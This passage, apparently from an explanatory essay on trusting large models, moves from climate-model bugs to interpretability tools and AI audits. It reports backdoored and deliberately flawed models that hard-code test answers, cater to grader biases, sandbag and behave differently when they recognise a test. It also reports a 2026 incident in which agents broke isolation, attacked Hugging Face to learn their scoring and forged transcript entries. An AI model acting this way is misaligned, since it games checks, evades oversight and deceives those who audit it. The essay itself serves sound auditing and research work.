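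### How many errors should a climate model have?

Climate models are much larger than CovidSim. Puy and Saltelli cite a study of 16 climate models, which average 500,000 lines of code, and CESM, a large American model, has about 1.3 million. They also quote an estimate that commercial software may contain 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines. The table applies those rates to each program size.

| Program | Lines of code | Errors at 1 per 1,000 lines | Errors at 25 per 1,000 lines |
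|---|---|---|---|
| CovidSim | 15,000 | 15 | 375 |
| Average climate model | 500,000 | 500 | 12,500 |
| CESM | 1,300,000 | 1,300 | 32,500 |

These are projections from industry, not counts of errors in the models. They also do not show how many errors affect a result. Puy and Saltelli cite a calculation that tries to fill this gap for a program of 20,000 lines with 10 errors per thousand. It assumes that a simulation runs half the code and that a tenth of the errors would distort the results without anyone noticing:

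20 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 10 harmful errors

If errors occur independently, the chance of having no harmful ones is then e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000, so a wrong result is almost certain. But this depends heavily on the assumed share of harmful errors. If that share were one in a thousand instead of one in ten, the program would have 0.1 harmful errors on average, and the chance of a wrong result would be about 10 per cent. Some bugs crash the program and others only misplace a label, so an inspector needs to know what the errors do as well as how many there are.

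### Counting the errors people found

Pipitone and Easterbrook (2012), in *Assessing climate model software quality*, counted the defects that developers had fixed in two global climate models, an ocean model and, for comparison, well-known open-source software. They made one count by searching the developers' notes on each change for signs of a repair, and another by counting formally reported problems that developers had fixed. The table gives the median number of defects per thousand lines of code, counting only those dated within six months of a version's release.

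| Software | Repairs in developers' notes | Reported problems that developers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean model | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Climate model A | 1.17 | 0.07 |
| Climate model B | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Apache web server | 3.59 | 0.76 |
| VTK graphics package | 1.22 | 0.01 |

Pipitone and Easterbrook conclude that the climate models seem to be at least as good as the other software. Apache had more repairs and more reported problems than the climate models. The comparison with VTK is less clear, because VTK had slightly more repairs but far fewer reported problems.

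The more serious difficulty is that people can count only the defects they find. Suppose two programs each have 500,000 lines, and users find 400 of the 5,000 errors in the first and 900 of the 1,000 in the second. The recorded defect rates are 0.8 and 1.8 per thousand lines, yet the first program has 4,600 errors left and the second has 100. The Shape of Code blog post *Low defect density implies climate code less, not more, reliable* (2012) makes this objection. Millions of people use Apache, whereas a climate model tends to run at a single site, and its users often do not know what the right answer should be.

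Pipitone and Easterbrook had raised similar doubts. They say defect rates are "effectively meaningless" for comparing projects unless conditions such as testing and reporting are similar. Easterbrook wrote on his blog that the favourable result "may well be meaningless" for large scientific simulations. Low defect counts could come from careful work or from a lack of searching, so the figures do not establish that climate code is unusually good, and they do not support the opposite conclusion either.

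At one major modelling centre, modellers closely review each other's changes before they enter the model. But Pipitone and Easterbrook also suggest that modellers may ignore defects that don't affect the science, even if those defects make the code harder to maintain. One modeller told them that the climate has many ways of moving energy around, which makes a simulation "tolerant to the inclusion of bugs". If so, many bugs have little effect on the forecast, which also makes them harder to notice.

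Approximations can also hide bugs. If the approximations in a model could make a result wrong by 3 per cent, nobody can tell from the output alone that a bug has shifted it by 1 per cent. Pipitone and Easterbrook describe how the software researcher Les Hatton tested programs in the 1990s without knowing the right answer. He gave the same data to nine programs that were supposed to process seismic measurements in the same way, and their results agreed to only one significant digit. Such a comparison shows that something is wrong, but not which programs are at fault.

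### Tracing a changed result in CESM

Finding the cause is easier when an earlier version of the model gave a different result. If programmers tidy up a climate model without meaning to change its science, they can compare the old and new output bit for bit. A new computer or compiler can harmlessly change the last digits of a calculation, so a difference does not always mean there is a fault. If the simulated climate itself has changed, the modellers have to find the code responsible.

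The map of CESM's variables in *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases*, by Milroy and colleagues, helps to narrow this search. If cloud cover has changed, for example, modellers can set aside any variable that does not feed into it, directly or through others. They then compare the old and new values of a variable through which many of the remaining calculations pass. If its value has changed, they look at what feeds into it; if not, they look for another route to cloud cover.

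This kind of search would not have explained CovidSim's poor match with observed deaths, because no earlier version of the program had matched them.

### How old climate projections turned out

Defenders of computational reliabilism would also ask whether climate models have forecast well. Puy and Saltelli cite *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather and colleagues, 2020) in a footnote about how models have grown, but the paper is mainly about their accuracy. It compares projections of global average temperature published between 1970 and 2007 with later observations. Most of the projections were consistent with the warming that followed, particularly once the researchers allowed for errors in modellers' assumptions about greenhouse gas levels and other influences.

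An example shows why they made that adjustment. Suppose modellers expect the heating effect of greenhouse gases to grow by 3 units and project 0.9 °C of warming, but the effect grows by 2 units and temperatures rise by 0.6 °C. The projection is 50 per cent too high only because the modellers overestimated future emissions. The model's figure of 0.3 °C of warming per unit is correct.

This adjustment is fairly safe for climate models because scientists can measure greenhouse gases separately from temperature. It would be harder for CovidSim. An analyst could correct the start date and R0, but would have to estimate them partly from the deaths the forecast was supposed to predict. A better match afterwards would therefore be weak evidence that the model's rules were right.

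Climate models' record of predicting temperature is a real success, and inspecting their code could not have provided that evidence. The record supports trust in projections of global average temperature much more than in forecasts of rainfall in a particular valley. It also gives Saltelli some support, because the oldest projections came from models far simpler than today's. As with Report 9's headline figure, a small model could predict one broad quantity well.

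## What can be seen inside a large AI model

The people who inspected CovidSim knew what its parameters stood for. The latent period, for example, is a length of time that epidemiologists can estimate from patients. A large neural network has billions of parameters, usually called weights, and none of them has such a meaning. Developers choose the network's layout and training data, and a training program then adjusts the weights until the outputs are good.

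Duede contrasts networks with linear regression, where each variable corresponds to something people can observe, so they can read the relationships directly. The apartment model that added $350,000 for each bathroom was easy to read in this way. A network with only two weights is already harder:

output = w₁ × w₂ × x

Suppose the right output always equals x. Setting w₁ and w₂ to 1 and 1 gives that output, and so does 0.5 and 2, or −1 and −1. w₁ doesn't measure anything by itself, because its effect depends entirely on w₂. In a large network, the effect of one weight may depend on millions of others.

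The sensitivity analysis that Puy and colleagues recommend therefore does not transfer directly. Epidemiologists vary β because they don't know an outbreak's real infection rate. A developer knows every weight exactly, and w₁ has no true value to estimate. An analyst could change the weights at random and see how much the output changes, but the result would not measure anyone's uncertainty about the world.

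Analysts can still vary a network's inputs to see which ones matter. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict one algebraic property, the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. By measuring how strongly each geometric property affected the network's error, they found the three that mattered most and used them to form a conjecture. They did not need to understand the network's weights, because a conjecture has to be proved by other means.

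AI developers also have plenty of cases with known answers, which many policy modellers lack. Developers hold some back from training and test the finished network on them. But Duede points out that such tests give only inductive support, since the test cases come from the same source as the training data. Random tests can also miss rare faults. If a chatbot misbehaves on one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random requests has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the fault.

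### Why watching the training is not enough

Developers who can't read a model's weights may not learn more by studying how training produced them. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that the training process is opaque too, even to people with full access to the code, the data and the weights at every step. They call this learning opacity and distinguish it from prediction opacity, which is not knowing what real-world patterns the finished network relies on.

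Most training programs repeat a simple rule:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The slope is the rate at which the network's error grows as a weight increases, so the rule moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate controls the size of the step. In the two-weight network, if x is 1, the right output is 1, and the error is measured by its square, the slope for w₁ is −2 × (1 − w₁w₂) × w₂. The table shows how w₁ changes when it starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1.

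| Value of w₂ | Network's output | w₁ after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.375 |

The same weight can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the other weight. Stein and Raidl call this feedback, because every weight affects the slopes and the slopes determine how every weight changes next. They suggest feedback may be why researchers have no workable theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop. Researchers have to run experiments instead, and often design them to favour the result they hope to show.

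The result of training also depends on the starting weights, which developers draw at random. In one experiment, drawing them from a different range changed the test error by about 12 percentage points. In another, a network learned its task with one choice of starting weights and failed to learn it with a different one.

The training data can have equally surprising effects. Researchers changed a single training image so slightly that people could not see the difference, and the retrained network gave different answers for 16 of 30 test images. The order of the data also matters. When researchers trained a network on simple shapes and then on varied ones, how well it classified new shapes depended on when they made the switch.

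Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. AI developers do have one advantage over climate scientists, which is that they can rerun the training program itself and so do not need an approximate model of it. But they usually have to try a change to find out what it will do.

This argument is stronger for how a network learns than for the finished network. Stein and Raidl expect, plausibly, that understanding how a network learned would help people understand its predictions. But an inspector may be able to find a fault in a trained network without knowing how it learned, just as a mechanic can find a fault in an engine without knowing how the factory assembled it.

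### Concepts spread over many neurons

Anyone inspecting a trained network first has to work out what its parts represent. Humphreys came to call the difficulty of doing this representational opacity. As Ratti explains it, scientific models usually have local representations, in which most elements stand for one element of the thing modelled. Deep networks have distributed representations, in which each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps to represent many concepts.

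Suppose two neurons respond to dogs and cars in a photograph as follows:

first neuron = dog + car

second neuron = dog − car

If the first neuron reads 3 and the second reads 1, the dog signal is 2 and the car signal is 1. Someone who looked only at the first neuron could not tell whether its 3 came from dogs, cars or both. The two neurons together contain the answer, but the inspector has to know how to combine them. Humphreys also worried that some of a network's representations might match no human concept, in which case the inspector would have no word to look for.

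Ratti replies that how serious this problem is depends on what people want from the network. Cancer biologists cannot turn a large network into an account of how a tumour develops. But if they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare its classifications with clinical and laboratory measurements. This is a good answer for a network with one narrow task, but it is less reassuring for a general chatbot, because its developers cannot list everything people will ask it to do.

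### Probes for a concept chosen in advance

Most inspection methods examine a network's activity on a particular input, not its weights. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it calculates a long list of numbers called an activation, which each layer updates. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses these scores to choose what to write next.

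A probe is a simple formula that estimates one concept from an activation:

score = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + ... + aₙhₙ

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the activation. To build a probe for dishonesty, an analyst collects honest and dishonest texts, records the model's activations on each, and fits the coefficients a₁ to aₙ so that the dishonest texts score higher. In the example with two neurons, a probe for dogs would have coefficients of ½ and ½.

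Probes take little compute and have detected some planted faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which probes detected misbehaviour by "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly only in response to a hidden cue.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses of probing. The analyst has to choose the concept beforehand, so a probe for dishonesty will not reveal a political bias that nobody suspected. A probe may also find information that the model does not use. For example, a loan model's activations might reveal an applicant's postcode even if it never affects the decision. To check whether the model uses the postcode, the analyst has to change that part of the activations and see whether the decision changes.

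### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder avoids the need to choose a concept first. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct the original activation from the list. A common way to train one is to minimise

reconstruction error + λ × total activity of the features

The penalty λ works much as it did in CORELS, where it kept the list of rules short. Suppose two neurons both read 3. The autoencoder has a feature for tax that raises only the first neuron, one for law that raises only the second, and one for regulation that raises both. It could describe the activation as 3 units of tax and 3 of law, a total of 6, or as 3 units of regulation. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the penalty favours the second, which has the smaller total.

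That is often a sensible choice, but the text may have been about both tax and law. The formula gives shorter descriptions a better score, and it doesn't measure whether the language model uses the same features.

The features are also unlabeled, so a person or another language model has to study the texts that activate each one most strongly and guess what it represents. Gurnee and colleagues add that training an autoencoder is expensive. Once trained, it produces more output than an auditor can easily use. Sheshadri and colleagues recorded the 50 most active features at every token of 50 prompts, then had a language model discard the tokens whose features had no common theme.

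### Tracing the steps through a replacement

*Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, describes a way to follow how one feature leads to another, which a list of active features does not show. The researchers trained a more interpretable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate certain parts of a language model, and replaced those parts with it. They then traced which features activated which others in this replacement model on a given prompt, and drew the result as a graph.

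Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. In a much simplified replacement model, the score for "Paris" might be

2 × France feature + 1 × capital feature

If the France feature is 3 and the capital feature is 2, the score is 8, and the France feature contributes three-quarters of it. The inspector can then trace the France feature's activation back to "champagne".

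Such a graph describes the replacement model, so it can mislead wherever that model differs from the original. Emulators of slow simulations have the same weakness, although a replacement model imitates a network's internal steps and not only its output. *Circuit Tracing* includes tools for validating the graphs and applies them to simple behaviours of an 18-layer model.

Researchers who used the graphs to study a range of behaviours reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they highlighted were successes. That rate is useful to scientists studying how language models work, but an auditor trying to rule out a hidden fault needs a much higher one, because the fault may appear only on prompts that the graphs fail to explain.

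### Words that a model has not written

In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues tried a different approach, inspired by neuroscience's global workspace theory. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the theory by contrasting the brain's unnoticed work, such as adjusting a reader's posture, with the few things that people can describe and deliberately think about. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similarly small part of a language model's activity that the model can readily put into words and also uses in reasoning. They take no position on whether models have subjective experiences.

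They found it with a method called the Jacobian lens. In effect, they calculated how a tiny change to an activation in a middle layer would alter the final activations for the same token and later ones. They averaged the answer over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J, for each layer. Apart from two rescaling steps, the lens is then

word scores = W × J × activation

where W is the table that the model already uses to convert its final activation into scores for tokens. The highest-scoring words describe what the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

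The averaging matters because the same activity can have different effects in different contexts. Suppose a small change in one direction raises the score for "France" by 3 on one prompt and by 1 on another. Its average effect is 2, so the lens associates that direction with France. A change in another direction raises the score by 4 on the first prompt and lowers it by 4 on the second. Its average effect is zero, so the lens does not associate that direction with France.

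The results can be easy to read. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the request nor the answer. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" before the model began its reply, while for a dose of 1,000 milligrams it showed "safe".

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these concepts. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues wrote at Anthropic's invitation, describes one of the tests. Researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When questioned, the model said the passage was in French and named the franc, instead of the peseta, as the country's currency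 before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

This is better evidence than a probe can give, because the answers changed when the researchers changed the concept. However, the activity the lens can read accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variance in any layer. This activity is more important than its small share implies, because removing the most active concepts impaired flexible reasoning while leaving most basic abilities intact. But a harmful habit as automatic as continuing a Spanish passage might never appear in the lens.

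### What the lens showed in two flawed models

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on two models that other researchers had deliberately given flaws. The first had learned to cheat on programming tests, and its bad behaviour had spread to other tasks. On 40 ordinary programming requests, the lens often showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" near the start of the answer. It showed almost no such words for a comparison model without the flaw. The signal was strongest when the researchers forced the answer to begin with "I", and weaker when the model wrote the opening itself.

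The second model had learned that the automated graders used in its training had biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It catered to these biases without telling users. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words even when the question was about multiplication, and never showed them for a comparison model. The logit lens, an older and simpler method, showed neither word.

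Gurnee and colleagues knew what was wrong with each model before they chose which words to count. An auditor would not have known this, and most of the top words for the second model were ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant". The experiments show that traces of the flaws were present, which is necessary for detecting them, but not that an auditor would have recognised those traces.

The lens may be more immediately useful for checking whether a test was realistic. During some safety tests it showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the scenario as artificial. When researchers suppressed those representations, the model sometimes behaved harmfully in ways the original test had not revealed. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a track record, and more tests of the same kind would not solve it, because good behaviour in recognisable tests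 may not continue outside them.

Asking a model how it reached an answer is not a reliable substitute for inspecting its internal workings. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a language model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the calculation it had performed.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with publicly available weights. In the same commentary, he predicts that the lens will be moderately useful to auditors as a source of hypotheses, but that it will miss important things and produce many false alarms. He says that basically no existing interpretability method reliably avoids these problems. The lens shows which concepts are active but reveals little about how the model calculated them.

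Some of these errors come from the lens's design. It can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection", a trick in which hidden text gives a model new instructions, appears as two separate words. Its list of words is also unordered, so if it shows "user", "deceive" and "assistant", an inspector cannot tell who is deceiving whom. The words it shows for roughly the first third of a model's layers are mostly meaningless.

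### Auditors who did not know the flaw

A fairer test is to plant a flaw and ask people to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with the model that catered to its graders' biases. The teams' access ranged from black-box, where they could only query the model and read its answers, to white-box, where they could also see its weights and internal activity. Three of the four teams found the hidden aim. In another experiment that year, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

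Skilled people can therefore find at least some hidden flaws in a large language model, which the apartment experiments could not show. But four teams are too few to compare inspection tools, and a team that has learned the answer cannot try again. Sheshadri and colleagues solved this problem by using an AI agent as the auditor, because it could start each audit with no information from the others.

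Researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. One behaviour was flattering users, and another was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on sample conversations that displayed it and others on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, again in two ways, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

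The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most audits it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of the 56 models and 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 in all. The table shows some of the results.

| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
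|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, with automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat, with automated writing of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, with automated answer openings | 51.6% |
| Chat, with transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, with internal changes meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box tools. The first has the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format, the second has it write what a user might say next, and the third has it continue an answer that the auditor has begun. In the automated versions, a second language model supplies many different inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, these tools were no better than chat.

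White-box tools gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and been given the weaker training against confessing. On models given the stronger training, they lowered success by between 3 and 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little overall benefit for any group.

Interpretability tools did help in individual cases. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI. By chatting with the model, the agent discovered this in only one of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of governments, it succeeded in eight. But automated text completion raised the figure to 15.

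### Evidence that the auditor did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent did not use the tool, as happened in two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion. At other times the tool distracted it. An agent that read transcripts from the automated auditing program found one model's excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for an agent that could only chat. But it found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 for the chat-only agent, because it spent less time exploring on its own.

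Sometimes the agent had the evidence and misunderstood it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. People made a similar error in the apartment experiments, where seeing the coefficients did not help them notice a badly overpriced apartment.

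These results are weak evidence that white-box access is unimportant, because Haiku 4.5 may be poor at interpreting internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between tools and agents to narrow as agents improve. The best black-box tools also require the auditor to be able to change the format of the input. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow this, and developers decide whether outsiders can do it.

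The benchmark is also easier than a real audit in some ways. Every model had a planted flaw, so the experiment could not measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound model. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a developer who received nine wrong guesses along with the right one would have to investigate them all. Sheshadri and colleagues add that flaws planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than flaws that develop gradually across a model.

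Even so, the average success rate was only 22.2 per cent on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. On these models, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of the 56 models most resembles a future AI system with an unplanned flaw, so relying on the success rate for the easier ones would be unwise.

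### How hard it is to find a circuit

An inspector who has found a suspicious behaviour may want the circuit responsible for it, meaning the set of components that together produce it. An obvious method is to switch off one component at a time and see whether the behaviour disappears. This fails if the network has a backup. Suppose

output = the larger of A and B

If A and B are both 5, switching off either leaves the output at 5, so neither seems to matter. The inspector has to switch off both to see their effect. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. At a million tests a second, the pairs would take half a second and the groups of three less than three minutes. But there are about 10^301 groups of all sizes, too many for any computer to test.

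There are too many groups of components to try them all, but, as with the paths through a program, other kinds of search may still work. A search might do little better than guessing if someone designed the network like a combination lock, so that only one unlikely group of components had any effect. A result about such worst cases does not show that ordinary trained networks are equally hard to search. It also does not settle whether a rough circuit, which explains most of a behaviour, could predict well enough when that behaviour will occur.

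An inspector can often use other evidence to narrow the search. For instance, if the France feature is active whenever the model answers "Paris", it makes sense to start there. Worst cases matter more if training has made a behaviour hard to detect, because such evidence may then be missing.

### Networks built to be easier to follow

Stein and Raidl suspect that reducing opacity may be "a pipe dream" unless developers build interpretable systems from the outset. One traditional way to do this is to choose the features by hand. In Ratti's example, psychiatrists help developers extract measurements, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex, from scans. A network given these measurements starts with quantities that doctors understand, whereas one given the raw scan has to construct its own. But the network may miss a useful pattern that the psychiatrists did not think to measure.

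Developers can also restrict the connections between neurons. If each layer has 1,000 neurons, and every neuron receives a signal from all the neurons in the layer before, there are a billion routes to each neuron from three layers back. If training forces most of the weights to zero and leaves each neuron with ten incoming connections, there are only 1,000 routes. An inspector could follow these much more easily, but would still have to work out what each neuron represents.

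Requiring most weights to be zero usually makes a network fit its training data worse. Unrestricted training could also produce any network that meets this requirement, so the best restricted network cannot fit the data better than the best unrestricted one with the same layout. Developers can add neurons to recover some of the lost performance, but the inspector then has more neurons to interpret.

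## Auditing large AI models: access, standards and law

Most current proposals accept the networks that companies already build and rely on audits, although governments could instead require companies to build networks that are easier to follow. In an audit, someone checks whether a model, or the company behind it, meets a set of requirements. People disagree about what an audit should involve in much the same way as they disagree about simulations.

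Someone who shares Saltelli's view would let companies deploy only what people can examine. Rudin's proposal to prohibit a black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists is a mild version. That proposal could work for bail decisions, but no interpretable model can do what a large chatbot does, so a strict rule allowing only interpretable models would ban chatbots. Someone who agrees with Lenhard and Winsberg that entangled parts cannot be checked separately would test the whole system by its outputs. Newman's argument implies that developers should have to document and test their models throughout development. A defender of computational reliabilism would rely on test results and incident records, and would want to know how they were collected.

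### What an auditor can do with each kind of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. The table adapts that list and separately shows fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor may establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Choose inputs and read the outputs | That a fault exists, if a query triggers it |
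| Some internal information (grey-box) | See, for example, how probable the model considered each possible next word | How close the model came to giving a different answer |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model on a few new examples | Whether it still has harmful abilities that safety training had hidden |
| Weights and internal activity (white-box) | Calculate which changes to an input matter most, and use probes and similar tools | Where in the network a fault arises, and how badly the model can behave |
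| Documents, data and staff ("outside-the-box") | Read code, training data and internal test results, and question developers | How a fault arose and what the developers did about it |

Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as part of white-box access, but a company can offer fine-tuning without releasing the weights, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5. An auditor can also have the weights but know nothing about the training data, or read every document without running the model.

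### The case against relying on queries

As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had mostly relied on queries when Casper and colleagues argued that this approach missed too much. Auditors cannot try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses affect the result. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying fault.

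An auditor who can only query a whole system also cannot tell how well each part works. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of dangerous requests, and a separate filter blocks 99 per cent of those answers. Users then receive harmful answers to 0.1 per cent of dangerous requests. The rate would be the same if the model gave harmful answers to 1 per cent of dangerous requests and the filter blocked 90 per cent of those answers. If both filters failed, the first system would give harmful answers ten times as often as the second. An auditor who can test each model without its filter will see this difference.

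Access to the weights makes it much easier to search for inputs that cause a failure. Suppose the input is a photograph stored as three million numbers. An auditor who can only query the model would need about three million queries to change each number slightly and see how the output changes. With the weights, a computer can calculate all three million effects together in roughly the time it takes to run the network a few times. The auditor then changes the photograph in whichever direction increases the error fastest.

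This is harder with text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, but researchers have found ways to do it. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed against models with public weights, and then worked on the private models too. Casper and colleagues use this to argue that many black-box attacks are indirect white-box attacks. An auditor without the weights can therefore sometimes use the results of white-box work.

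Researchers have found that fine-tuning a language model on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo its safety training. An auditor who tries this learns what a criminal could do with stolen weights, or what a customer could do if the company sold fine-tuning access, whereas ordinary queries would show only that the model usually refuses harmful requests.

Casper and colleagues also think white-box access can provide evidence that a fault is absent. They give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor can use queries to collect many conversations in which it does not do this. If a classifier cannot predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence, because the model seems to lack the information it would need. But the classifier might be too weak to find the information.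 In the experiment with 56 flawed models described in the previous section, the best black-box tools beat the white-box ones. That weakens the practical case for access to weights, at least with current tools, but the experiment did not test access to developers' documents or staff.

### The case for queries as a minimum

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Querying a system provides evidence about that system, which a general description of the company's methods does not. The same test can be used on different systems regardless of their internals, and black-box access carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more access.

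It also holds that query results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is too strong if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives that possibility as one reason for deeper access. Even without that problem, it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings tested, according to Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary for more reasons when evaluators test several models acting together instead of one.

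Timing matters as well as access. Outside evaluators often tested a model shortly before its public release, although OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. The model could do serious damage during that time, and the damage may depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model.

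### What the records of one incident revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out a task in many steps) when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders examine its records. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the access they had.

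The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They established that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored, and less to steal the answers. The evidence for this motive is the agents' written reasoning, which may not always be accurate.

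They did all this without querying the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Auditors may need at least black-box access to predict what a model will do, but METR did not need it to reconstruct what a group of agents had already done.

The choice of records also mattered. The investigators first received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample may leave out agents that exchanged messages but never joined the attack. After the investigators reported this kind of limitation, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. This set overlapped with the first. The investigators then substantially expanded and revised their report.

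To check that the larger set was reasonably complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board. Tracing all 100 messages would put the missing share below about 3 per cent, by the rule of three. Many transcripts were missing small pieces. More worryingly, agents had inserted false entries into about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the false entries that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they could not rule out a successful deception elsewhere.

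Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average were two million, the whole set would contain about two billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to finish it. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. These agents made errors that nobody noticed for some time, tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and may have lied, which METR could not rule out. Even so, METR says nobody could have done a similar investigation in the same time without them.

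The investigation was also limited by agreement. The team spent six days at OpenAI, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. METR wants later investigations to answer such questions. According to The Decoder, METR proposes tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking that the planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

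The question about a wider pattern has since become a legal one. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California is suing OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general says the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. These are allegations, and a count of incidents would not give the failure rate. Eighty incidents in 10,000 runs would be one in 125, while 80 in ten million would be one in 125,000. The count also depends on how carefully a company searches, as it does with bugs in climate models, because a more careful search will find more incidents. An auditor needs the company's records to work out the rate.

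### Secrets and how to protect them

Companies have reasonable grounds for limiting access. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and a rival could learn a lot from the training methods. But a developer can also use secrecy to avoid scrutiny. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

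They propose technical, physical and legal protections. One technical protection is to keep the weights on the company's computers and let auditors submit programs to run there. An auditor could fit a probe or fine-tune the model this way without receiving a copy of it. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and then have the company run them on the real one.

Even this needs care, because some results reveal the weights indirectly. If an auditor learns that a neuron's activity is 2 and that the activity multiplied by a weight is 6, the auditor can work out that the weight is 3. With enough such results, someone could reconstruct part of the network. Casper and colleagues therefore want a way to settle disputes about particular requests. They admit that nobody has yet designed an interface that is secure, comprehensive and flexible enough.

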